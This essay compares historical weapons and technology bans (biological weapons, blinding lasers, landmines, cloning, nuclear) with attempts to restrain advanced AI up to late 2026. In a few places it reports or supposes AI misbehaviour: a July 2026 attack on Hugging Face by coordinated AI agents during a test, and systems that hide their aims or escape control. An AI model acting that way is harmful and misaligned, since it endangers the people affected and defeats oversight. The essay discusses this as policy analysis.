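The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons, including their development and possession. President Nixon had already closed the American offensive programme in 1969. Germs were slow and hard to control, and a country with nuclear weapons did not need them to deter anyone. The convention had no inspectors or organisation to check compliance. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had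 a veto.

The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositary governments. At about the time it joined, it set up a network of supposedly civilian institutes called Biopreparat to develop the weapons it had just renounced. The whole programme, including military laboratories, eventually employed tens of thousands of people. They worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, and some tried to make antibiotic-resistant bacteria.

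In April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth, but some respected Western scientists found the official story plausible, and nobody could go there to check. The Soviet biological weapons programme continued for another decade. The secret began to come out in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain and described his work. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Matthew Meselson's team then traced where the Sverdlovsk victims had been on the day of the accident and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

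The norm against biological weapons was about as strong as such norms get. Almost nobody defended the weapons in public, and the Soviet government itself condemned them. The norm did not stop the Soviet programme, because disapproval only works on what other people know about. Secrecy brought the chance of detection close to zero, so the threat of even very severe disgrace had almost no deterrent effect.

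Disapproval inside Biopreparat was weak too. Its scientists were well paid, and many believed that the Americans were lying about having stopped their own programme. They could not discuss the work with foreign colleagues, who might have told them otherwise. The scientists who kept to the moratorium on recombinant DNA knew one another and read one another's papers, whereas Biopreparat's staff belonged to a closed community whose members approved of the work.

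The stigma may still have had some effect. A government that denies owning a weapon cannot openly threaten anyone with it, or train ordinary troops to use it. There is no confirmed case of the Soviet Union using these weapons in war after it joined the convention, though nuclear deterrence could also explain that. A leak from a weapons laboratory can also kill people even if no government decides to attack.

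### Blinding lasers

By the early 1990s several armies were developing lasers that could permanently blind a soldier from a distance. The Red Cross brought experts together to study the injuries, and Human Rights Watch publicised the American projects. A Chinese company was already advertising a portable laser at arms fairs. In October 1995 governments agreed on a protocol that bans lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness and forbids members to supply them to anyone. It came into force in 1998, before any army was known to have used such weapons on a large scale.

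Campaigners against autonomous weapons often cite the protocol on blinding lasers as proof that governments can ban a weapon before they deploy it. It does show that, but several circumstances helped. People especially fear blindness, and doctors could describe the injury exactly. The major powers also gave up very little, because their soldiers can usually shoot an enemy who is close enough to blind. Any army that used the lasers would also have to expect its own troops to be blinded.

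The protocol's wording protected all the uses of lasers that armies cared about more. They may still use lasers to measure distance, guide bombs, damage an enemy's sensors or dazzle people temporarily, even if somebody loses their sight by accident. The protocol has no inspectors. Armies appear to have complied, but it is hard to know how many would have bought the weapon without the ban. The protocol is therefore good evidence that states can prohibit a weapon before armies adopt it, but weak evidence that a prohibition can stop an army from using a weapon it thinks it needs.

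### Leaving the landmine treaty

More than 160 countries had joined the Ottawa treaty against anti-personnel mines by 2025. The treaty bans possession as well as use, and members destroyed tens of millions of stored mines. Russia, China and the United States never joined.

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. They said the military threat to countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces needed to be free to choose how to defend NATO's eastern edge. Two weeks later Finland announced that it also intended to leave. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February. Ukraine said in the summer of 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, because Russia was not bound by it and was laying mines on a huge scale. Under the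 treaty's terms a country at war cannot leave until the fighting ends, and several members objected that the treaty does not permit suspension either.

The governments' estimate of the risk of invasion had changed, but there was no new evidence that mines were less cruel than people thought in 1997. Mines are a cheap way to slow an advancing army, which had seemed unimportant while a Russian invasion looked unlikely. These governments had accepted the norm sincerely enough to destroy their stocks, but they gave it up when it began to look like a military disadvantage. Russia had never accepted the norm, which made the decision easier to defend at home.

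They also left openly and lawfully, and promised to protect civilians and obey the other laws of war. The promises suggest that the stigma has not vanished. But their allies imposed no serious penalty, and disapproval came mainly from the Red Cross, campaigners and some of the remaining members. One of those members, Norway, also borders Russia but stayed, so the threat alone did not determine whether a country left. Norway had been one of the treaty's original sponsors, and its foreign minister argued that weakening the commitment would make it easier for warring countries to use the weapons again.

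Most countries are still members of the mine ban treaty, as Percy and Sandholtz, who argue that norms rarely die, could fairly point out. But most of those members do not expect to fight a Russian army. The five that left were among the members most likely to have a military use for mines, so by Finnemore and Sikkink's test of which states are critical to a norm, they matter more than their number suggests.

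### Stigma compared with inspection

Using a weapon is much easier to condemn than owning one. A gas attack leaves victims, photographs and chemical traces, so everybody can see that a government has broken the norm. Building a stockpile harms nobody immediately, and its owner can say that it exists only to prevent an attack. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and those that signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty as nuclear powers suffer little stigma for owning them. The chemical and landmine treaties did ban possession, but the major powers had already lost interest in chemical weapons, and three of them have not joined the landmine treaty.

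| Weapon | Did the rule cover possession from the start? | International inspection | What happened when a government wanted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No, only from 1997 | Since 1997 | Syria hid part of its stock and used it |
| Biological | No, only from the 1972 convention | None | The Soviet Union built a large secret programme |
| Blinding lasers | No, only use and transfer | None | No large-scale use known |
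| Anti-personnel mines | Yes | None by a standing body | Five members left openly |

Inspectors matter most while a weapon is still being developed, because the public has nothing to condemn yet. They raise the chance of detection, which makes both legal penalties and disgrace stronger deterrents. They also give governments that want to comply some assurance that a rival is not secretly getting ahead. The Americans lacked this assurance, and so did the Soviet scientists who believed that the Americans had kept their programme.

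Inspection has limits. Inspectors mostly see what a government declares, as in Syria, and they depend on other countries to act on what they find. Inspection also works better for some technologies than for others. A uranium enrichment plant is large and has few innocent uses, while the equipment for growing a dangerous bacterium is much the same as that for making a vaccine. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would expose companies' trade secrets without catching a determined cheat.

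## Comparing AI with the precedents

Supporters of restraint in AI point out that people have turned down valuable technologies before. Opponents mostly accept this, but they think AI differs from them in its profits, its cost and how easily people can copy it. The dispute is therefore mainly about AI itself. Some of the facts that both sides relied on in 2022 and 2023 have since changed.

### The case that restraint could carry over

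Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that concern about safety or ethics has held back valuable technologies quite often. She was responding to the many people who feared advanced AI but thought slowing it down was hopeless. Her examples include human cloning, genetic modification of people, nuclear power, geoengineering and much medical research. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She finds human genetic technology especially striking because countries held back without any explicit agreement, even though she thinks the technology would have made them more competitive.

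Grace also thinks that economic forces are weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year in 1930. Penicillin is a good example of a valuable technology that was neglected for a decade, but nobody was selling it in those years, whereas AI companies already have customers.

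Her most original argument is that coordination doesn't require a grand treaty. Hardly anyone eats sand, and nobody had to negotiate this, because eating sand is bad for the person who does it. People who like Victorian clothes don't wear them to work because it would look odd. Some rules about acceptable speech last, even if few people accept the reasons for them, because people fear being punished for not condemning those who break them. Any of these mechanisms could discourage AI researchers without a world government. Self-interest, as in the sand example, is the most powerful, but it works only if builders believe the technology would harm them.

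*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) lists the bioengineering of humans, which would include cloning, among the things humanity has limited, along with weapons of mass destruction and eugenics. It proposes that governments ban AI systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, but allow powerful tools that lack this combination. Governments would do this through legal caps on computation, strict liability for harm and controls built into chips. Aguirre therefore uses the precedents to show that people can choose to refuse a technology, not that disapproval would be enough to enforce the choice.

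Jeffrey Heninger, whose case studies AI Impacts published, argued in 2023 that stopping AI would not require a police state. Regulation almost ended the construction of new American reactors after 1978, while the rest of the economy kept growing. In his view, an industry that regulators suppress in one country usually does not reappear in another, because innovation needs skilled people, capital, the rule of law and a prospect of profit. Countries that flout international rules rarely offer all of these. He also thinks preventing an invention is much easier than stopping others from copying it. His examples are pauses of about fifty years, and he admits that they are much weaker evidence about a thousand-year ban.

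But American regulation did not stop China from building reactors. Opponents of an American AI pause fear the same outcome, and China already has the people, money and companies to continue developing AI. Heninger's argument works better for a pause that both countries accept.

Malo Bourgon heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international agreement to halt work on superintelligence. In Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), he uses heritable genome editing as his model. He says tens of thousands of people could do this work alone, yet it rarely happens because anyone who does it loses funding and colleagues. He concludes that a treaty on AI would not have to catch every violator, since a shared belief in the danger would help enforce it. He Jiankui's case supports only some of this. People who knew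 about his project did not report it, and his prison sentence came from the Chinese state.

### Barnett's objections and the answers to them

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, gave a 10% to 50% chance that governments would delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed end date. He expected even a temporary halt to be hard to lift, because nobody could prove that a system was not hiding its intentions. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power was supposed to last three months but became part of a permanent phase-out.

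He argued that a long halt would still eventually fail unless a world government enforced it. Governments all want to tax capital, but they have never managed to abolish tax havens, because a country that keeps its taxes low attracts money. A country that broke an AI ban would gain far more. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) lists human cloning among the red lines that have held, but also warns that prohibition alone rarely stops a technology from spreading and may drive it underground or offshore.

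Falling costs are central to Barnett's case. He inferred from an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs that developers should eventually be able to train human-level AI with about 10^24 arithmetic operations, which cost roughly $1 million in 2023. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. If a ban made hardware eleven times as expensive, about three and a half halvings, or seven to ten years, would cancel the increase. Better algorithms might cancel it sooner. Barnett cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given performance in computer vision halved about every nine months. That rate would cancel the ban's effect in about two and a half years.

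These rates come from years when the field was attracting a lot of money and talent. Heninger expects algorithmic progress to slow dramatically during a long pause, as both move elsewhere. It probably would slow, but nobody knows by how much.

A reader asked Barnett how many human clones had ever been born, even without a police state to prevent it. Barnett agreed that a long taboo on AI was possible, but gave several reasons to think it unlikely.

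Barnett argued that well-funded companies were already trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and he doubted that this had ever been true of cloning. He also thought the payoff from AGI would be larger and come sooner. A reader replied that eugenics, too, was popular in polite society until the Nazis. This shows that a cause with powerful supporters can lose its standing, but eugenics did so only after mass murder had discredited it. Barnett's point about companies is stronger in 2026 than it was when he made it.

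Barnett guessed that cloning one person might cost tens of millions of dollars. He expected AGI to become much cheaper, and one rich person would need to build it only once, because anyone could then copy it to other computers. So far he has been wrong about the most capable models, which still need enormous data centres. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites an estimate that the computation used to train top models grew 1.5-billion-fold in fourteen years, doubling every five or six months. But he was right that a given level of ability gets cheaper. Bourgon, who supports a halt, says developers can match a model's ability two years later with far less computation. A norm would therefore have to restrain only a few rich companies at first, but many more actors later.

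The chips that train AI also run video games, so Barnett thought a taboo would have to affect ordinary life. The reader replied that governments would need to ban only huge concentrations of chips, leaving consumers alone for a long time. This is a good answer for the early years of a halt, but it weakens as efficiency improves and training takes fewer chips.

Barnett also pointed out that few people felt disgust at GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The reader thought people might feel it once AI controlled robots that could do their jobs. This has not clearly happened. People may resent losing work to a machine, but resentment is different from the disgust that cloning provokes, and many of them use AI themselves.

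Finally, he doubted that the world would ever fully agree that AI threatened human survival, because the arguments were speculative and a dangerous system might behave well at first to deceive people. The reader conceded that this was a serious problem and compared it to asking for a global lockdown in December 2019, before the deaths from Covid began. Some misbehaviour is now visible, such as the July 2026 break-in described in AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report*. Such incidents make the danger less speculative, but they don't show whether a much more capable system would reveal its aims while people could still stop it.

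### What Korzekwa and Maas expect to carry over

Rick Korzekwa, who summarised Heninger's case studies for AI Impacts, expects the power of social norms to be the main thing that carries over to AI. He thinks the world would be much safer if building AI in defiance of regulations seemed as villainous as infecting people in a medical trial without authorisation. But he doubts that AI researchers would accept such a norm the way climate scientists accepted the one against geoengineering. That norm kept a new subject out of a small research community, whereas AI research is already large and many people have built their careers on it.

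He is also unsure whether limits on deployment would slow development. Reactor builders lose their skill when orders stop, but an AI company might make a dangerous system more capable through internal tests, without releasing it. He is more hopeful about copying the review boards that approve medical trials, because their members do not profit from the work.

Korzekwa wrote that the lessons of nuclear power would apply better if powerful AI needed large facilities and equipment that governments could easily track. Powerful AI still needs these in 2026, but it is uncertain how long that will last.

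Maas's Verfassungsblog article is more doubtful that states could agree on a ban, since AI lacks many of the features that made bans on weapons possible. Maas still thinks past restraint was more common than a theory of rational self-interest would predict, and he suggests some less obvious ways to encourage it, such as redirecting investment in hardware. Neural networks, the technique behind modern AI, may have arrived decades late because early money and attention went to a rival approach. Funding different approaches could therefore slow a dangerous one without anyone having to obey a taboo. This would have been much easier before companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the current approach.

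### Ten factors compared

The table compares AI with human cloning, heritable genome editing and nuclear weapons. The entries are judgements about 2026, and some would change if AI became much cheaper to build.

| Factor | Human cloning | Heritable genome editing | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value the builder captures | Small, from few customers | Possibly large, mainly from enhancement | Security for a state, not profit | Very large, and already arriving |
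| Capable actors | Few laboratories | Tens of thousands of people | Nine states have them, and more could | A few companies at the frontier |
| Cost trend | Falling slowly | Falling | Still high | Rising at the frontier, falling fast for a given ability |
| Visibility | Low once the child is born | Low once the child is born | High for tests, moderate for enrichment | High for data centres, low for what they compute |
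| Clarity of the line | High | High | High for use, lower for possession | Low |
| Ordinary uses of the same tools | Animal cloning, fertility treatment | Gene therapy, research | Nuclear power | Much of modern computing |
| Disgust | Strong | Mixed | Strong towards use | Weak, though many people are afraid |
| Scientific agreement | Strong that it is unsafe | Strong that it is too early | Strong about the effects | Divided about the size of the risk |
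| Military value | Almost none | Little | Very high | High |
| Careers that depend on it | Almost none | Few, but growing | Many, mostly in government | Very many |

AI resembles nuclear weapons in its military value but has little in common with cloning. It differs from all three technologies in how much money developers can make before they reach the stage that a norm would forbid. Companies can sell the AI systems they build at each step towards superintelligence, whereas partial progress towards cloning a child earns nothing.

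#### What the builders stand to gain

When Korzekwa wrote in 2023, annual funding for AI was about $100 billion, and Microsoft had recently invested $10 billion in OpenAI. Capital spending by Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon alone was projected to reach $725 billion in 2026, though not all of it is for AI (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). In August 2026, Reuters cited a source saying that Anthropic's annual revenue run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*). The same month, The Business Times reported that OpenAI's was above $40 billion (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*). American firms are also adopting AI quickly. The share using it rose from 18% to 22% in eight months (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, *Preparing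 workers for an uncertain AI future*, August 2026).

Under the decision rule, disgrace stops an actor only if it outweighs the expected gain that remains after costs and legal penalties. Suppose a company would spend $100 billion building superintelligence and expects to earn $300 billion from it, after allowing for the chance of failure. No law forbids the project, and it is too large to hide. The company will go ahead unless the loss of standing would cost it at least $200 billion. These figures are illustrative, but $200 billion is about three times Anthropic's annual revenue. Disapproval would have to drive away most of the company's customers, staff and investors. A fertility clinic making the same calculation might give up over a loss of a few million dollars.

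Aguirre thinks AI companies hope to capture a significant fraction of the world's $100 trillion annual output by replacing human labour. A 1% share would be $1 trillion a year, equal to the low estimate of solar geoengineering's value to the whole world. An AI company can charge its customers for what it provides, whereas no single country could collect all the benefits of a cooler planet.

However, the companies' 2026 revenue comes from systems that a norm against superintelligence would still allow. The decision rule counts only the value a forbidden technology adds beyond its best substitute. If Aguirre is right that controllable tools could provide most of what people want from AI, including better medicine and faster science, the temptation is smaller than that revenue suggests. The companies would reply that a system far more capable than people could do things no such tool can. The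 size of the temptation depends heavily on who is right, which current sales figures can't show.

#### Where to draw the line

A rule against superintelligence is harder to state than a rule against implanting a cloned embryo, because it has to describe something nobody has built. Korzekwa points out that a data centre training an AI may look much the same as one updating a search engine, while people soon notice when someone starts building a nuclear power plant.

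*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends a limit on computation, such as 10^25 operations for a training run. Regulators could measure the computation before training starts, just as embryologists could count fourteen days. But better algorithms would let developers reach the same ability with less computation, so experts would have to keep lowering the limit. The paper suggests using tests of AI ability to decide when to do so. Like computation, the number of days was only a stand-in for what people cared about, so the 14-day rule had a similar problem when embryoids began to imitate later stages of development in less time.

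#### Who objects and who depends on it

Disgust at cloning has lasted even though it is hard to defend. Even The New Atlantis, which wants a ban, says the deeper sources of American opposition are difficult to articulate. People who fear AI can give clearer reasons, such as lost jobs or loss of control. These reasons make the fear easier to defend but also easier to remove, because a company can answer them with evidence of safety. A norm based on fear is therefore more likely to delay a technology than to rule it out permanently.

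AI researchers take the danger of AI seriously but have not agreed to stop developing it. Grace reports that the median researcher in surveys gave AI a 5% to 10% chance of destroying humanity. Aguirre notes that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have signed a statement that AI poses a risk of extinction. An AI researcher who concludes that AI is dangerous may have to leave a job to oppose it, whereas nearly all the scientists who agreed that cloning was dangerous could oppose it without giving anything up.

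Cloning did have influential defenders. Karpf, in *the myth of technological inevitability*, recalls that Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's chief technology officer, called the fear of clones a form of racism in a 1997 magazine essay. But Microsoft did not sell clones, so the bans did not hurt its business. Technology executives who oppose restrictions on AI today would be defending their companies' main product.

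### How many breaches the world could survive

A norm against cloning can fail occasionally and still be worth having. One cloned child would not change the world much, just as three gene-edited children did not. Korzekwa notes that the risks of most past technologies grew with the amount people built. For example, two nuclear plants produce about twice as much waste as one. However, a single uncontrolled AI system might endanger everyone.

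Suppose that ten actors are able to build such a system, and that each has a 1% chance of breaking the norm in any year. Over twenty years there are 200 chances for a breach. If they are independent, the chance that nobody breaks the norm is

**0.99^200 ≈ 0.13**

If ten actors each independently have a 1% chance of breaching a norm in any given year, the chance of at least one breach in twenty years is about 87%. For a 90% chance of no breach, each actor's yearly risk would have to be about 0.05%, or one in 1,900. With only three capable actors, each still at 1%, the chance of twenty years without a breach rises from about 13% to about 55%.

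Independence is a strong assumption, because the same government, treaty or public mood could influence all ten actors. If there were an even chance that all ten actors have a yearly risk of zero and an even chance that they all have a yearly risk of 2%, the average would still be 1%, but the chance of no breach would rise to about 51%. The calculation also treats every breach as equally serious, although inspectors might interrupt a training run or the system might turn out to be harmless. The result is therefore not a forecast, but it shows why a record that would count as a great success for the norm against cloning could be inadequate for AI.

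### Why AI might be easier to restrain

Bourgon says that one company builds the machines needed to make advanced chips and another makes almost all of the chips. He thinks it would be easier to stop someone from building a very large data centre than from enriching uranium, since uranium comes out of the ground and centrifuges are not extremely complicated. The researchers at MIRI want governments to put large data centres under inspection, borrowing the idea of declaring and monitoring facilities from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The cloning and genome editing precedents offer nothing comparable, because an ordinary fertility clinic has most of the equipment.

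He expects these controls to work for ten or twenty years, but not for fifty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives one reason. People learn from much less data than AI systems do, so far more efficient algorithms probably exist, and somebody who found one might not need a large data centre. The proposal therefore looks for ways to control research as well as chips. It cites precedents including American laws that let the government keep inventions secret, and export rules that hindered private work on cryptography until 1996. The export rules are an uncomfortable precedent for controlling software, because the government relaxed them as commercial demand for cryptography grew.

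#### A danger that falls on the builder

A state that builds a nuclear weapon expects it to threaten others. An AI that escaped control could kill its builders too, so they have a reason to hold back even if nobody would condemn them for building it. Grace uses a simple game to show how much this risk to the builders matters.

In an ordinary arms race, each of two players decides whether to build. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. Each does better by building, whatever the other does. Now suppose that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster that costs both players ten units. Player A's average results are these:

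| | B builds | B refrains |
|---|---|---|
| A builds | −6 | −1 |
| A refrains | −10 | 0 |

Each player should build if the other builds and refrain if the other refrains. Two players who trusted each other could both hold back, and neither would have a reason to cheat. In an ordinary arms race, each would be tempted to cheat.

With Grace's payoffs, the result depends on the chance of disaster. A player does better by building if that chance is below 45% when the rival refrains, or below 90% when the rival builds. The median surveyed researcher's estimate of 5% to 10% would therefore leave both players in an ordinary arms race. Grace admits that her numbers are made up and that extinction would be a loss far more than ten times the cost of building AI. If the disaster meant a loss of a hundred units instead of ten, a player would gain by breaking mutual restraint only if the risk were below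 about 8%. But a player who expected the rival to build would still do better by building until the risk reached 90%, because refraining would not prevent the disaster.

Warnings may therefore be enough to keep two cautious rivals from starting a race, but not to stop them once each believes the other is racing. A norm could help mainly by changing what each expects the other to do, and inspections could make those expectations reliable. Two actors can also disagree about the size of the same risk. In Grace's game, an optimist who puts the chance of disaster at 2% sees an arms race, while a pessimist sees a reason to stop.

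### What the nuclear analogy is good for

Researchers compare AI with nuclear technology far more often than with cloning. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use the nuclear case to draw lessons for AI. These works cover the first years after the discovery of fission, rivalry between states, international institutions, and safety rules within countries.

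The similarities they mention are the scale of possible harm, the mixture of civilian and military uses, and the strategic advantage for whoever leads. The differences are at least as important. AI is software, it improves quickly, and private companies lead its development. Governments also don't agree about the danger as they did after Hiroshima. Bourgon also concedes that the destruction of two cities showed everyone what the bomb could do, while there is no superintelligence yet for people to see and fear.

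Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even when the technologies differ, because we can also learn from policies that would fail for AI. Many authors want an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but most of them stress that changing software is much harder to monitor than nuclear material. Several therefore recommend controlling chips instead, although chips are not radioactive and are harder to detect. Unlike nuclear material, a trained model can also leak as a file.

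The early history of nuclear control also suggests that countries may reject an agreement they consider unfair. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead. Some writers Hatz reviews think China would see an AI agreement the same way if it locked in an American advantage. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to keep the bomb from spreading further.

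Before the bomb existed, the physicist Leó Szilárd tried to avert the danger by urging colleagues to keep fission research secret, with limited or ambiguous success. Soviet spies later infiltrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. Toby Ord concludes that an AI company should not count on using a secret lead to solve its safety problems at the last moment.

Hatz also notes that there was only one nuclear age, and nobody can rerun it with different choices. Researchers can learn from it, as from every other precedent here, which mechanisms are possible, but not how often they would work.

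### Narrow norms and a norm against superintelligence

AI as a whole is too broad to compare with any of these precedents. A norm against one military use of AI has little in common with a norm against building superintelligence, so each needs a different precedent.

Bourgon mentions that the United States and China have agreed to keep AI out of decisions to fire nuclear weapons. Like the protocol on blinding lasers, such a norm forbids one use, leaves every profitable use alone, and requires states to give up little, because few leaders want a machine to start a nuclear war for them. Only the nine governments with nuclear weapons need to follow it. The main weakness is that outsiders cannot see what software a country has put into its command system. A government that feared a surprise attack might give AI more of the decision than it admitted, as the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons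 after renouncing them.

He suggests that the two countries could next agree not to let companies publish models with dangerous abilities, such as finding weaknesses in computer systems. This would be easy to check because a breach would be public, as it is with the norm against using gas. But the agreement could survive only a few breaches, since nobody can recall a published model once others have copied it.

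Mirror life is the closest precedent for a norm against developing superintelligence. Nobody has made either one, the first success might be irreversible, and the danger would extend to the people responsible. In both cases the useful work leads gradually towards the dangerous result, so a limit on only the final step could come too late. The important difference is that several scientists who hoped to make mirror cells changed their minds before any business depended on them, whereas AI already has businesses built on it. The controls on nuclear and chemical weapons, with their inspectors and legal penalties, are therefore a better guide to enforcement for AI than the mirror-life campaign.

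IVF is the best guide to how such a norm might collapse. Louise Brown's birth weakened the stigma because people could see that she was healthy. A company that built superintelligence and showed it curing diseases might win the public over just as quickly. But this would be much less reliable evidence of safety than Brown's health was, because a system with hidden aims might behave well while people could still switch it off.

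## Norms attempted for AI, 2017 to December 2026

Researchers and campaigners have been asking AI developers to hold back since at least 2017. The record is short, but it concerns AI itself, so it helps check the comparison with older technologies. A company that pauses its work may be obeying a norm, but it may instead be fixing a fault, protecting its sales or preparing for a law it expects.

### Principles and a pause letter

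In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute invited AI researchers and company heads to Asilomar, where biologists had met in 1975. The participants agreed on 23 principles, each of which at least 90% of them supported. Thousands of people later signed the principles, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Elon Musk.

Most of the principles describe what AI should be like, such as that superintelligence should serve widely shared ethical ideals. By Finnemore's test these are not norms, because they don't give anyone in particular a duty. A few come closer, such as the principle that development teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. But even these don't specify what a company should stop doing or when, so it would be hard to accuse a company of breaking them. As far as anyone knows, no company changed its plans because of the principles.

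The biologists in 1975 were deciding how to end a halt already in force, whereas the AI researchers had not halted anything. But they repeated what critics saw as the main weakness of the 1975 meeting, that experts defined the problem as one they could solve themselves. In 2017 some of the AI experts ran the companies whose conduct was in question. Norm entrepreneurs had appeared, as in the first stage of the norm life cycle, but they had not yet proposed a rule that a company could clearly keep or break.

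In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no leading laboratory announced a pause.

Musk signed the letter, although he had registered his own AI company, xAI, that month. xAI released its first model in November 2023. The model was weaker than GPT-4, so he kept to the wording of the letter while joining the race that its signatories wanted to slow. This apparently did not deter investors, who put $6 billion into xAI in May 2024.

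Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time. He also complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. OpenAI was doing roughly what the letter asked, but apparently because it had already planned to, so a company's own schedule can easily be mistaken for compliance.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent. He compares studying their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But the letter's signatories also wanted time for laboratories to agree on safety rules and for governments to build up oversight, and neither task required more capable models.

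### Red lines and a prohibition

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines" for AI, meaning uses and behaviours that no country should allow, such as giving AI control of nuclear weapons. The signatories included some senior employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They left governments to choose the lines, which made the call easier to sign but meant that there were no specific rules to break yet. By the start of December 2026 governments had not agreed on a list of red lines.

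The October 2025 statement on superintelligence called for a ban on one act, developing superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, signed it, as did public figures as different as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. No head of a leading AI company signed. Meta had named a division Meta Superintelligence Labs a few months earlier and kept the name, which suggests that it did not fear a stigma against building superintelligence.

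Most of the signatories had nothing to withhold from a company that ignored them, because they were not its customers or investors and few of them worked for it. The biologists who called for the 1974 halt on recombinant DNA had much more leverage.

AI companies' own staff have more power over them. In July 2026 employees of AI companies called for slower development in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains how such pressure can work. When Anthropic hires someone who was attracted by one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

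Skilled staff are scarce, so losing them is a real penalty for a company with a bad reputation. The evidence, however, is Amodei's account of his own company. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much a practice mattered to them. The risk of losing staff also pushes companies to copy one another's precautions while they continue to build, which is less than the employees' letter asked for.

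### Amodei's proposal and its opponents

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei asked the leading AI companies, including his own, to improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed that OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents might be able to take over much of the internet through a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the danger if companies used it for safety research.

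He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

Amodei specified that pacing did not mean halting. His proposal differs from nearly all the earlier norms, which forbid an act such as implanting a cloned embryo. There is no single moment when a company breaks a norm about speed, and two honest people could disagree about whether the same company was going too fast.

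Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither of them endorsed the whole plan. Hassabis also expressed support, according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* by the blogger Alberto. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the whole industry did not need to slow down, ETV Bharat reported in September.

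Working with the evaluators is the clearest change in conduct so far. By the end of November, Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun to do so. But thezvi says the companies are withholding some of what an employee would see, to protect their trade secrets. Admitting evaluators would let outsiders check a later promise to slow down, but it doesn't slow anything down by itself. That makes it more like the inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention than like the norm against chemical weapons.

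#### Objections from Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected the proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". If he is right, a country that slows down alone could lose everything that matters. Alberto reports that Altman responded indirectly that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize. Norm entrepreneurs commonly offer esteem to leaders who join. In November, Trump told Fox News that he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but not if it would destroy trillions of dollars of value (Frudd 2026, in *Bessent*).

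Beijing had a different objection, dismissing the proposal as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto. He also quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called it an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei's own essay partly supports this reading. He argues that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work without giving up the American lead, and he wants the United States to keep restricting China's access to chips. China could reasonably see an agreement on those terms much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

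Answering both objections at once will be hard. A slowdown looks tolerable to Washington because the United States is ahead, but a promise to preserve that lead makes it unacceptable to Beijing. Both countries are critical states for this norm because most of the companies that could break it are in them.

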